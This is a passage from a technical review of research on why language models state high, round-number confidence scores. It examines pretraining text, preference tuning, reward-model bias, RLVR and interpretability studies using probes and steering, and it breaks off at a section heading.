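To measure a preference for a set of integers $S$, Ansari divided its total probability by the share it would have if every integer were equally likely:

$$\text{ratio}(S) = \frac{\sum_{n \in S} P(n)}{|S|/N}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no preference. The table leaves out the endpoints, 1 and $N$, because models tend to avoid them whether or not they are round. Each figure is a median over 16 test conditions for base models or 33 for tuned models, including some models outside the 15 pairs.

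| | N = 20 | N = 30 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, multiples of 10 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Base, other multiples of 5 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Tuned, multiples of 10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Tuned, other multiples of 5 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The last column is the most reliable because it covers nine multiples of ten and ten other multiples of five. At $N = 20$, the only multiple of ten apart from the endpoint is 10.

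Base models chose multiples of ten about as often as they would if they picked every number equally often, even though they should show the effect of frequency in text most clearly, having had no further training after pretraining. They slightly favoured the other multiples of five, which Ansari attributes partly to a weak preference for odd numbers. The frequency of round numbers in text is therefore not enough to make a model choose them in every context.

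Ansari's tuned models avoided round numbers when choosing random integers. At $N = 100$, the medians imply that they gave multiples of five a total probability of roughly 2%, whereas chatbots asked for their confidence wrote such numbers in 89% to 97% of reports. The tuned models almost never chose 100, which was the dominant confidence value for two of Dai and Wang's models.

Models could in principle produce both results by imitating what people do in each context, because people round their estimates but try to make a random choice look random. Ansari cites research in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9, perhaps because 7 looks spontaneous. But that research doesn't show that people avoid round numbers. If models had learned such a habit from pretraining text, the base models should also have shown it.

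The avoidance appeared only after tuning. Ansari suggests that the tuning data may contain human habits of choosing numbers, but could not test this. A habit can therefore look human without coming from pretraining. Chatbots could have learned to state their confidence as "95" from the example responses used in supervised fine-tuning, which people or other models wrote.

Tuning could also turn a base model's mild preference for round confidence numbers into a strong one, but the evidence on random numbers doesn't show that it does. In all 15 of Ansari's pairs, tuning made the model choose integers less evenly. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, which went from choosing almost evenly among the numbers 1 to 30 to choosing 17 with a probability of almost 1. But only three pairs had the same most likely number before and after tuning at $N = 30$. Lovering and colleagues found that the top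 choice stayed the same more often, in 48% of cases, when models had to pick a number from a short interval. In those tests, tuning raised the average probability of the top choice from 28% to 66%.

Ansari's result is limited evidence about confidence. The two worked examples for the base models had 4 and 9 as their answers, which may have made those models slightly less likely to give round numbers. Ansari also didn't ask the models for their confidence, so any comparison with stated confidence is between different models as well as different tasks. No published study seems to have tested both tasks on the same models. Ansari planned to include Gemma 2 9B, which Cacioli had tested for stated confidence, but the computer ran out of storage.

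### Number habits in other tasks

Grading is more like stating confidence than picking a random number is, because the model has to estimate something on a scale. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. It preferred multiples of five, and across their experiments the most common grade was 65. Without human grades for the same essays, we can't easily tell how many deserved a 65. Still, the model favored round numbers without clustering near the top of the scale, which suggests that rounding and high scores can occur separately. The result also fits the idea that models round when a task looks like an estimate but not when it looks like a random draw.

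Lovering and colleagues looked at whether the frequency of a number affects how a model uses it. A typical prompt describes a bag with 17 red and 99 blue marbles, from which somebody draws one without looking. The next word should be "red" with a probability of 17/116, or about 15%. The researchers measured how far each model's token probabilities were from the correct ones, then looked up how often each number occurs in Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens.

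All eight base models were worse calibrated on these colour problems when one number was much more frequent than the other. The rank correlation between the frequency gap and the calibration error was between 0.55 and 0.71, where 1 means the two always rise together. The relationship was reversed in the four GPT models, which were all tuned, with correlations between -0.40 and -0.61. Results for the other tuned models were mixed.

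Differences in the size of the numbers could produce correlations in both directions, even if their frequency in text had no effect. Small numbers generally occur more often in text than large ones, so two numbers that differ widely in frequency often differ widely in size too. A model that gives both colours about the same probability will make larger errors as the bag becomes more lopsided, while a model that always picks the more common colour, as the GPT models tended to do, will make smaller errors.

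### How to test the imitation hypothesis

Researchers could easily apply Ansari's method to confidence. They could take a base model with a public training corpus, show it a question and an answer followed by "I'm", and calculate the probability of every continuation from "0% sure" to "100% sure". The prompt would contain no instructions or example numbers to copy. They could then compare these probabilities with how often the same phrases occur in the corpus. A close match would support the idea that the model imitates its pretraining text. If the base model spread its probability evenly but the tuned version concentrated it on multiples of five, the habit would have to come from later training. Testing both correct and incorrect answers would also show whether the base model already has a ceiling effect.

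Testing base models with the usual "Confidence:" prompt is harder because they often need examples to follow the format. Zhou and colleagues tested verbal expressions of confidence instead, giving GPT-3 about 50 examples. In one version, the examples included an expression of certainty such as "I'm sure" wherever the model's own probability for the correct answer was above 0.5. On 100 new questions, GPT-3 was right 80% of the time when it used such an expression and 79% when it didn't. In another version, the examples taught it to add expressions of doubt to unlikely answers. It was then right 74% of the time with a hedge and 83% without one. A base model can therefore learn the format from examples, and the hedges gave some information about whether an answer was right.

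A base model may copy the numbers in its prompt's examples, so if those are all 80 or 90, round replies aren't evidence that the habit comes from pretraining. Examples with numbers such as 37, 62 and 84 would make a better test, because copying wouldn't explain why a model still wrote multiples of five. If it wrote other numbers, the result would be ambiguous, since it might only be copying.

The most decisive test would be to train two small models on the same corpus, but change every "90% sure" to "87% sure" in the second model's copy. If the second model wrote 87 where the first wrote 90, the text would be the cause. Giving both models the same chatbot tuning would show whether the difference survives. A third model could train on a copy in which only statistical phrases such as "95% confidence interval" are changed. If it wrote 95 less often after "Confidence:", part of the habit would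 come from scientific writing and not from people saying how sure they are.

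## Does preference tuning push stated confidence upward?

Pretraining text explains why the percentages are round better than why they are high, so preference tuning is the other main possible cause of the high values. In the proposed mechanism, people prefer responses that sound confident, so the reward model learns to score those responses higher. The language model then gets more reward for stating a high number, even if its answers are no more accurate than before.

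### How a confident number could earn reward

Two replies to the question about Kazakhstan's capital, this time with confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, might both say "Almaty", with one adding "Confidence: 9" and the other "Confidence: 2". The answer is wrong, so the 2 is the better report. A reward model that can't check the fact might still score the first reply 1.2 and the second 0.4. Under the usual loss for reward models, that gap of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%, that a person would choose the first reply.

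In PPO, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $R(c)$ is the reward for stating confidence $c$, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best balance between the two is

$$\pi(c) = \frac{\pi_0(c)\, e^{R(c)/\beta}}{\sum_k \pi_0(k)\, e^{R(k)/\beta}}.$$

Suppose the starting model writes 9 in 60% of cases and 2 in the other 40%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of 9s rises to 88%, and mean confidence goes from 6.2 to 8.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model would write 9 more than 99.9% of the time. Training usually stops well before it reaches this optimum, but the example shows how tuning can turn a moderate tendency to write 9 into a near-certainty. Accuracy stays at zero because both replies give the same wrong answer.

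DPO optimizes for the same balance. Solving the formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant, so researchers can compare a tuned model with its starting model to see which responses the tuning implicitly rewards.

This account is weakest in explaining numerical confidence. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets seldom ask for or contain confidence scores, so annotators have rarely compared a stated confidence of 9 with one of 2. The reward model would have to learn a preference for confidence from words and apply it to numbers.

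### Do people prefer assured answers?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models. If people like confident answers, expressions of certainty should be more common in the responses they preferred than in the ones they rejected.

| | In preferred responses (%) | In rejected responses (%) |
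|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("I'm certain") | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| Uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe") | 4.47 | 5.02 |

Hedges and assurances were both slightly more common in the rejected responses. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged responses 8% less often than assured ones and 9% less often than plain ones, which contained neither hedges nor assurances. They chose plain responses 9% more often than assured ones. The data therefore show that people disliked hedging, but they show no preference for assurance.

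A reward model trained on these datasets showed the same preference much more strongly. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. Plain replies averaged 4.03, assured ones 0.82 and hedged ones -1.86. Under the same formula as before, these averages mean an assured reply beats a hedged one 94% of the time, and a plain reply beats an assured one 96% of the time.

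Preference tuning could still push stated confidence upward even though the reward model gave its highest scores to replies that expressed no confidence. When a prompt demands a number, the model can't give a plain reply, and lower scores for hedging are enough to favour a high number over a low one. Plain replies may also convey confidence without stating it. The 25 participants in one experiment relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on assured ones.

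People may have rejected hedged responses because they were worse, rather than out of bias against hedging. When the researchers tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with expressions of certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those with expressions of uncertainty. If responses in the preference datasets follow a similar pattern, a reward model that can't check facts could learn to use tone to predict quality. It would then mistakenly favor the more confident of two responses that differ only in tone, as in the Almaty example.

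Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. The original GPT-3 and a version with supervised fine-tuning both hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while a later version with preference tuning expressed certainty more often than it hedged. This is good evidence that preference tuning can make a model sound surer. The LLaMA 2 base models and their chat versions differed in the same way, but the chat versions had been through both kinds of tuning, so that comparison can't separate their effects. These results cover only confidence expressed in words, and preference tuning may not have the same effect on numerical confidence.

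### The same response with a different number

Leng and colleagues tested directly whether reward models give higher scores to responses with high stated confidence. They used RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better ("chosen") response and a worse ("rejected") one. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, then appended "Confidence:" and a random number to the responses, between 7 and 10 for high confidence and between 0 and 3 for low. The reward models included ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, built for PPO, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which they used as an implicit reward model.

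| Condition | First response | Second response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen | Rejected | Usually preferred the chosen response |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low number | Rejected, high number | Preferred the rejected response much more often |
| Chosen response twice | Chosen, high number | Chosen, low number | Consistently preferred the high number |
| Rejected response twice | Rejected, high number | Rejected, low number | Consistently preferred the high number |

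The last row is the most important. A reward model could reasonably favour a high number on a good response, because such a response deserves confidence. On a rejected response, it should have favoured the low number if it detected the poor quality. The condition with reversed numbers shows that the preference for high numbers can also outweigh real differences in quality.

Leng and colleagues found the same preference in every other reward model they tried, though its strength varied. The preference weakened but persisted when they removed the instruction to rate confidence. The weakening suggests that the reward models respond at least partly to what the number means, not just to its size. A stricter test would replace "Confidence: 9" with "Doubt: 9", which should reverse the preference if the models respond to meaning.

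However, a rejected response isn't always wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected answer gives sensible advice on how to clean a car thoroughly, so adding "Confidence: 2" to it would be odd. The instruction also asked for confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness", which makes a low number on a decent response look like a mistake. Some of the preference for high numbers may therefore be justified. Repeating the test only on short factual answers known to be false would remove this problem, but no such study seems to exist, nor does any published replication on the reward models of 2025 and 2026.

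### The same models before and after tuning

A reward model's bias affects a language model's stated confidence only if the language model learns that bias. Leng and colleagues first compared two public SFT models with their preference-tuned versions. One pair was based on Llama 3 8B and tuned with PPO, and the other was based on Tulu 2 7B and tuned with DPO. All four models answered CommonsenseQA and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The preference-tuned models' ratings were mostly at the top of the scale, while the SFT models' ratings were more spread out. The researchers report the same pattern on five other datasets.

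They then ran PPO themselves, starting from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. According to the paper, ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but the Llama results contradict this. Its ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across six datasets and two prompt styles. With direct answers, Mistral's ECE rose on five of the six datasets, by less than 0.02 each time.

ECE also falls when accuracy rises and stated confidence stays the same, so the sum of accuracy and ECE is a better guide to stated confidence. Mean confidence can't exceed this sum, and should be close to it when a model is overconfident almost everywhere, as these models were. The table shows the sum as a percentage, averaged over the six datasets for direct answers. It includes two public DPO models that Leng and colleagues also evaluated. The last column is for a version of PPO in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts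 asked for a confidence score.

| Starting model | SFT | Ordinary PPO or DPO | PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | 94.1 | 95.2 | 99.7 |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO (different SFT version) | 95.0 | 98.4 | |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 94.7 | 95.2 | |

Stated confidence seems to have risen in every case, although by only about half a point to three points under ordinary tuning. An improvement in ECE can hide this rise. On CommonsenseQA, the Llama DPO model's ECE improved from 0.39 to 0.30, but only because its accuracy rose from 55% to 69%. The upper limit on its mean confidence also rose, from 94% to 99%.

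The last column is the best test of the mechanism, because here the reward model scored responses that contained confidence numbers. Llama ended up at the top of the scale. On the school maths problems of GSM8K and on an object-counting task, its AUROC was exactly 0.5 and its ECE equalled its error rate, as would happen if it wrote 10 after every answer, the way Ben wrote 95. When the researchers used a reward model retrained to favour low numbers on rejected responses, ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.12 instead of 0.22, with almost the same accuracy. The reward model's preference therefore affects the numbers a language model learns to write.

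Mistral changed much less, possibly because Leng and colleagues trained it more gently, with a learning rate five times lower and an initial penalty five times stronger. How much PPO raises stated confidence probably depends on how aggressively developers train the model, and we can't infer what happened in a company's training run from published experiments on small models.

Before any preference tuning (the SFT column), the first Llama model's mean confidence was already as high as 94%, although it answered only 51% of the questions correctly. Its average AUROC was 0.55, so its stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. PPO with confidence prompts lowered the AUROC to 0.51. In this experiment, preference tuning removed most of the little remaining variation in confidence but did not create the high confidence.

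### Training on correctness alone

Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Human preference for an assured tone doesn't affect this reward, so if RLVR also raises stated confidence, people's dislike of hedging can't be the whole explanation.

In theory, RLVR shouldn't favour any particular number. In the Almaty example, both replies would get a reward of 0, and if the answer had been right, both would have got 1. Wang and colleagues give a formula that makes this precise. Suppose a model has already written its answer and now picks one of several confidence values, where value $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and expected reward $u_i$. The pressure to make value $i$ more likely is

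$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average expected reward over all the values. When the reward depends only on the answer, every $u_i$ is the same and the pressure is zero. RLVR could still change stated confidence indirectly, because the same network produces the reasoning, the answer and the number.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that RLVR inherently makes models overconfident. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common RLVR method that compares several responses to the same question, and tested it on competition maths problems. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper uses both token-based and stated confidence, so the increase may not have been in the stated numbers. If it wasn't, this result is not evidence that RLVR pushes stated confidence closer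 to 100%.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than the measurement. They claim that any model that maximises expected correctness must put all its probability on one correct response. But if a question has two correct responses, a model that gives each of them half the time is also right every time and earns the same reward. Training may often converge on a single response, but the reward doesn't require it. The argument also concerns the probability a model assigns to whole responses, not the confidence it states.

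*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B, from its base version through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but compared only next-token probabilities. These became more concentrated at every stage. After RLVR, 852 answers met the paper's criteria for a confident error, 13.7 times as many as in the base model and 37% more than after DPO. Those ratios imply about 62 confident errors in the base model and 620 after DPO, so most of the increase came before RLVR.

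We can't tell from these counts what percentage Tülu 3 would have stated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of preference-tuned models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities.

RLVR can also increase overconfidence without changing the stated numbers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, reports that on factual questions, RLVR mainly made models attempt far more of them. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions, get 48 right and state 90% confidence each time. Its accuracy is 80%, so its confidence is 10 points too high. If after RLVR it answers all 100 questions, still at 90% confidence, and gets only 8 of the extra 40 right, its accuracy falls to 56% and the gap grows to 34 points. A fair comparison must therefore use questions that the model attempted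 both before and after training, as the position paper did.

### Why later training may leave the ceiling in place

The ceiling can survive even when the reward penalises wrong confidence numbers. Before any further training, Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three models stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their wrong answers had high numbers too. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of

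$$z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. This reward is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The model still used few different values, so it had mostly moved its default toward its average accuracy.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers a model tries, so it pushes only weakly toward a number the model rarely states. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 50%. The penalty $(c-z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, averages 0.4525 for 95% and 0.25 for 50%, so training should favour 50%. The formula for the training pressure gives about 0.051 toward 50% if the model already states 50% half the time, but only 0.002, 25 times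 weaker, if it states 50% once in a hundred tries.

Even after this training, Qwen3-8B's confidence hardly followed the difficulty of the questions. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier set of problems, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that stated confidence in programming tasks clustered at the same few values for right and wrong answers, both after ordinary GRPO and after two methods that explicitly train calibration.

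This result shows that RLVR can leave a ceiling in place, but not that it creates one. The same logic applies to preference tuning, because PPO learns from responses that the model itself writes. If the SFT model already writes mostly 9s and 10s, a biased reward model has many high numbers to reinforce and few low ones. In that case, SFT would set the range and preference tuning would narrow it.

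### How much does each stage explain?

Preference tuning has the best causal evidence, but the measured effect is small. In the first Llama experiment, stated confidence was up to 43 points above accuracy before PPO and up to 46 points above it afterwards, even in the version that rewarded confidence numbers directly. PPO had a larger effect on the spread of Llama's reports, which went from some variation to almost none. Leng and colleagues used a scale with only eleven values, so their experiments don't show whether preference tuning increases rounding on a scale from 0 to 100.

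A large part of the ceiling was already there when preference tuning began, so more evidence about SFT would be very useful. Human preferences may still have contributed to that earlier ceiling, because developers often use responses from existing chatbots as SFT examples, and those chatbots may have learned to sound sure through preference tuning. An SFT model could then copy the habit from them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with confidence numbers.

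It's also unclear how much of the ceiling comes from pretraining, because base models are hard to test. Cacioli dropped a hypothesis that relied on a base model's stated confidence before registering the study. In a preliminary check, the base version of Llama 3 8B had stated no confidence when given a text to continue. Leng and colleagues' comparisons start at SFT, and the three models that Wang and colleagues sampled were finished public releases. Zhou and colleagues did test base models, which hedged more than they expressed certainty, but the test covered only verbal expressions, not numbers. The high numbers in the SFT models could therefore come from SFT or from a tendency acquired in pretraining that the base models didn't show.

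No result so far isolates an effect of RLVR on stated percentages. The reward for correctness does not directly favor high stated numbers, and the clearest stage-by-stage evidence concerns token probability. Ma and colleagues found an increase from 0.88 to 0.98, and this assessment would change if the same experiment, run on stated numbers alone, gave the same result.

Preference tuning doesn't necessarily raise stated confidence in every model. The recent Claude models presumably also learned from human or model preferences, but their stated confidence on satellite images was too low. Whether tuning raises or lowers confidence depends on which responses get a higher reward, and developers can change that.

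The materials for a much better test already exist. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) lists separate SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the public datasets used to train each version. Researchers could use Ansari's method on every version, including the base model, to calculate the probability of each number after "Confidence:". Giving all versions the same fixed answers would keep changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison. If the probability of 90 or more on wrong answers jumped between the base and SFT versions, researchers could search the SFT data for the examples that caused the jump.

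## Does the model hold finer information than the number it states?

A model that writes 95 after every answer may still distinguish internally between answers that are likely to be right and answers that are not, but lose that information when it writes the number. In that case, developers only have to connect an existing signal to the output. The model may instead have no graded estimate of its own reliability, and developers would then have to teach it to form one.

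### How researchers look inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict something, such as whether the answer is correct. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations. They usually compute the direction by subtracting the average activations in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases.

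A probe can show only that information is present. Patching and steering change the computation, so they can show that an activation affects the stated number.

### A signal that predicts accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of correct answers as the model's chance of success. They trained a probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in that share across test questions, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

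A second probe predicted the number the model would state, and explained up to 85% of the variation in that number. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 is the same direction and 0 is perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but doesn't express it in the number it states.

Perpendicular probes can still agree, however. If $w_a$ and $w_c$ are the weights for accuracy and stated confidence, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the correlation between the two probes' outputs is

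$$\frac{w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{(w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_a)(w_c^\top \Sigma\, w_c)}}.$$

The outputs of two perpendicular probes can still agree perfectly, for example if each probe uses a different activation and the two activations always rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and found average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets (79 degrees). This makes it less likely that a single pair of probes missed a shared direction, but angles still don't measure how closely the outputs agree. The stated numbers are better evidence of a gap, since Qwen's ECE on maths problems was 0.36.

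*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes between the chance that a model will solve a problem and the chance that the answer it has just given is correct. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe predicts only the first. It could do well by detecting that a question belongs to a hard topic, but it can't distinguish a good attempt at that question from a bad one. It is still more informative than a constant stated confidence of 95%.

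The researchers then used the probe's prediction to choose how strongly to steer the stated number on each question. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Because the probe supplies the estimate and the model only outputs it, the result shows that the stated number can be adjusted but doesn't show that the model could have used the signal unaided. The scores use the average of 50 stated numbers per question, whereas a user normally sees one.

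The unsteered results also suggest that tuning raised stated confidence considerably in two of the three model families, though they can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. On maths problems, the base Llama model's stated confidence averaged 45 and the base Qwen model's averaged 66, while both instruction-tuned versions averaged about 88. Mistral's averaged about 64 before and after tuning. These levels are uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of averages for the same unsteered base models. On MMLU, for example, the base Llama model's average is 48.5 in one table and 18.7 in another.

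*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Stated confidence correlated with accuracy at only 0.04 before training, while a probe on the fine-tuned models reached 0.73. But fine-tuning may have created some of that information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that the signal already exists in the pretrained model and that training only sharpens the readout.

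### When the model computes its confidence

A model could work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it could do so while processing the answer and store the result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

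Steering at the line break immediately after the answer changed the reported confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Models of this kind use only earlier text when they process a token, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for confidence that comes later. Steering also worked at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to report its confidence, with the effect peaking in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break.

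The researchers then copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Reported confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question had much less effect. This is good evidence that the line-break activations contain information about confidence, not only about the answer's content.

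To trace the route, the researchers used a shorter prompt with a scale from 0 to 9 and blocked the last token from using information from particular earlier positions. Blocking the line break changed the stated digit in up to 21% of cases. Blocking the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. The last token therefore seems to retrieve a stored result instead of reassessing the answer. But the digit stayed the same in most cases even with the line break blocked, so other routes probably contribute. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the main mechanism but not the only one.

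The storage may also be less automatic than it looks, because the prompt began by introducing the text as an answer the model had given earlier, which could suggest that an assessment would follow.

The stored information is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%. These percentages measure how well researchers can predict the stated confidence, not whether the answer is right. Average token probability separated Gemma's right and wrong answers slightly better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The extra information may include useful judgement, but it also includes whatever makes the stated confidence less accurate.

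### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then stated their confidence from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they copied the conversation and replaced the answer with the correct one. They then measured how this changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones just before it wrote its confidence.

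They focused on cases where the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one, so inserting the correct answer sharply reduced its preference for high numbers. They then traced this difference through the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP blocks, which process the information at each token.

In Qwen, 3,000 of the network's 527,743 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect, and cutting them removed 75% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers. Eight of the ten highest-ranked components on one dataset were also in the top ten on the other two.

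Zhao and colleagues then steered those ten components away from high confidence. The table gives ECE for the steering strength that worked best in each case. PopQA consists of factual questions about people and things, many of them obscure, and NQOpen consists of questions that people typed into Google.

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
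| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.109 |

These improvements don't show that steering uncovered a graded estimate. A model that gets 20% of questions right and always states 20% confidence has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Llama's results on PopQA were almost the same, with an ECE of 0.020 and a Brier score of 0.161. At a slightly weaker steering strength, its ECE was worse (0.063) but its Brier score was better (0.146). This suggests that the stronger steering improved calibration partly by making the reports more uniform. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would have shown how well the stated confidence separated right answers from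 wrong ones.

A further experiment shows what these components respond to. When asked about the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician, the model answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement for such answers. The table gives the average change in Qwen2.5-3B's preference for high numbers on PopQA.

| Replacement | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | -8.50 |
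| Correct answer in other words | political leader | -8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | -7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | -8.68 |

The preference fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was right, wrong or absurd. In these cases, the model's confidence depended on whether the answer was its own and hardly at all on whether it was right.

But the choice of cases limits this conclusion. Zhao and colleagues left out wrong answers for which inserting the truth had raised confidence. When they repeated the search on those answers, they found different components, none of them in the original top ten. The model may therefore have a route that responds to correctness as well as the one that inflates confidence.

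### Does the stated number depend on the answer?

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue in *ADVICE* that a model's stated confidence barely depends on its answer. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. For each answer, they calculated how likely the model was to give each possible confidence rating. They compared these distributions between pairs of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Most values were near zero, and they treated anything up to 0.1 as similar.

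That threshold allows fairly large differences. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of stating 9 and a 10% chance of stating 2 after one answer, and the chances are 60% and 40% after another. The divergence is about 0.09, so the two distributions count as similar, but the average confidence falls from 8.3 to 6.2. Some of the sampled answers may also have been different wordings of the same answer, which should receive the same confidence.

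The paper's phrase "nearly answer-independent" is therefore probably too strong. However, these models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Across three models and three datasets, the AUROC of the default reports was between 0.50 and 0.56. Telling the model to consider its answer raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. Seo and colleagues then trained the models to take the answer into account, with much better results.

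Zhao and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their own, although replacing the answer had a large effect in the cases they selected. Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma's confidence dropped to the lowest category when they erased the information in the answer. These findings are compatible if stated confidence depends on whether an answer resembles one the model would give. Seo and colleagues compared answers that the model had produced itself, while Zhao and colleagues brought in answers from outside, many of which would not resemble the model's own.

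If the answer adds so little, researchers might lose nothing by asking for confidence first. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) call this Answer-Free Confidence Estimation in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They gave models ten multiple-choice science questions at a time and asked them to estimate, without answering any, how many they could get right. The models answered the questions in response to a separate prompt. For comparison, the researchers also used a quiz-style prompt to ask for the ten answers and the estimate together.

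| Model | Average ECE, answers and estimate together | Average ECE, estimate only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.179 | 0.132 |

These averages come from the paper's nine results per model, because its averages for Claude and GPT-4o appear to be swapped. The paper lists GPT-4o's reduction as about 64%, but that is Claude's figure, and GPT-4o's was 26%.

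Part of the gain comes from lower stated confidence, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. On college biology, where Claude got about 90% right, its ECE rose from 0.079 to 0.171. But its confidence also followed difficulty better. When Claude gave only the estimate, its accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence of at least 72% on college biology and at most 43% on expert-level physics. With the quiz-style prompt, its mean confidence was about 89% even on expert-level physics, where only 24% of its answers were right.

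Claude could therefore recognise hard sets of questions, but this ability hardly showed in its estimate when it also had to answer them. Xu and colleagues suggest that answering the questions interferes with the assessment. Their method gives one number for ten questions, so it can't show whether the model would recognise which of its answers were wrong.

Miao and Ungar report a related effect that they call "reasoning contamination". When they asked a model only for its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as -0.63. But they asked for the confidence first and measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reasoning itself therefore can't have caused the change, though the instruction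 to do both tasks may have.

### Why Gemma 3 27B gives more varied reports

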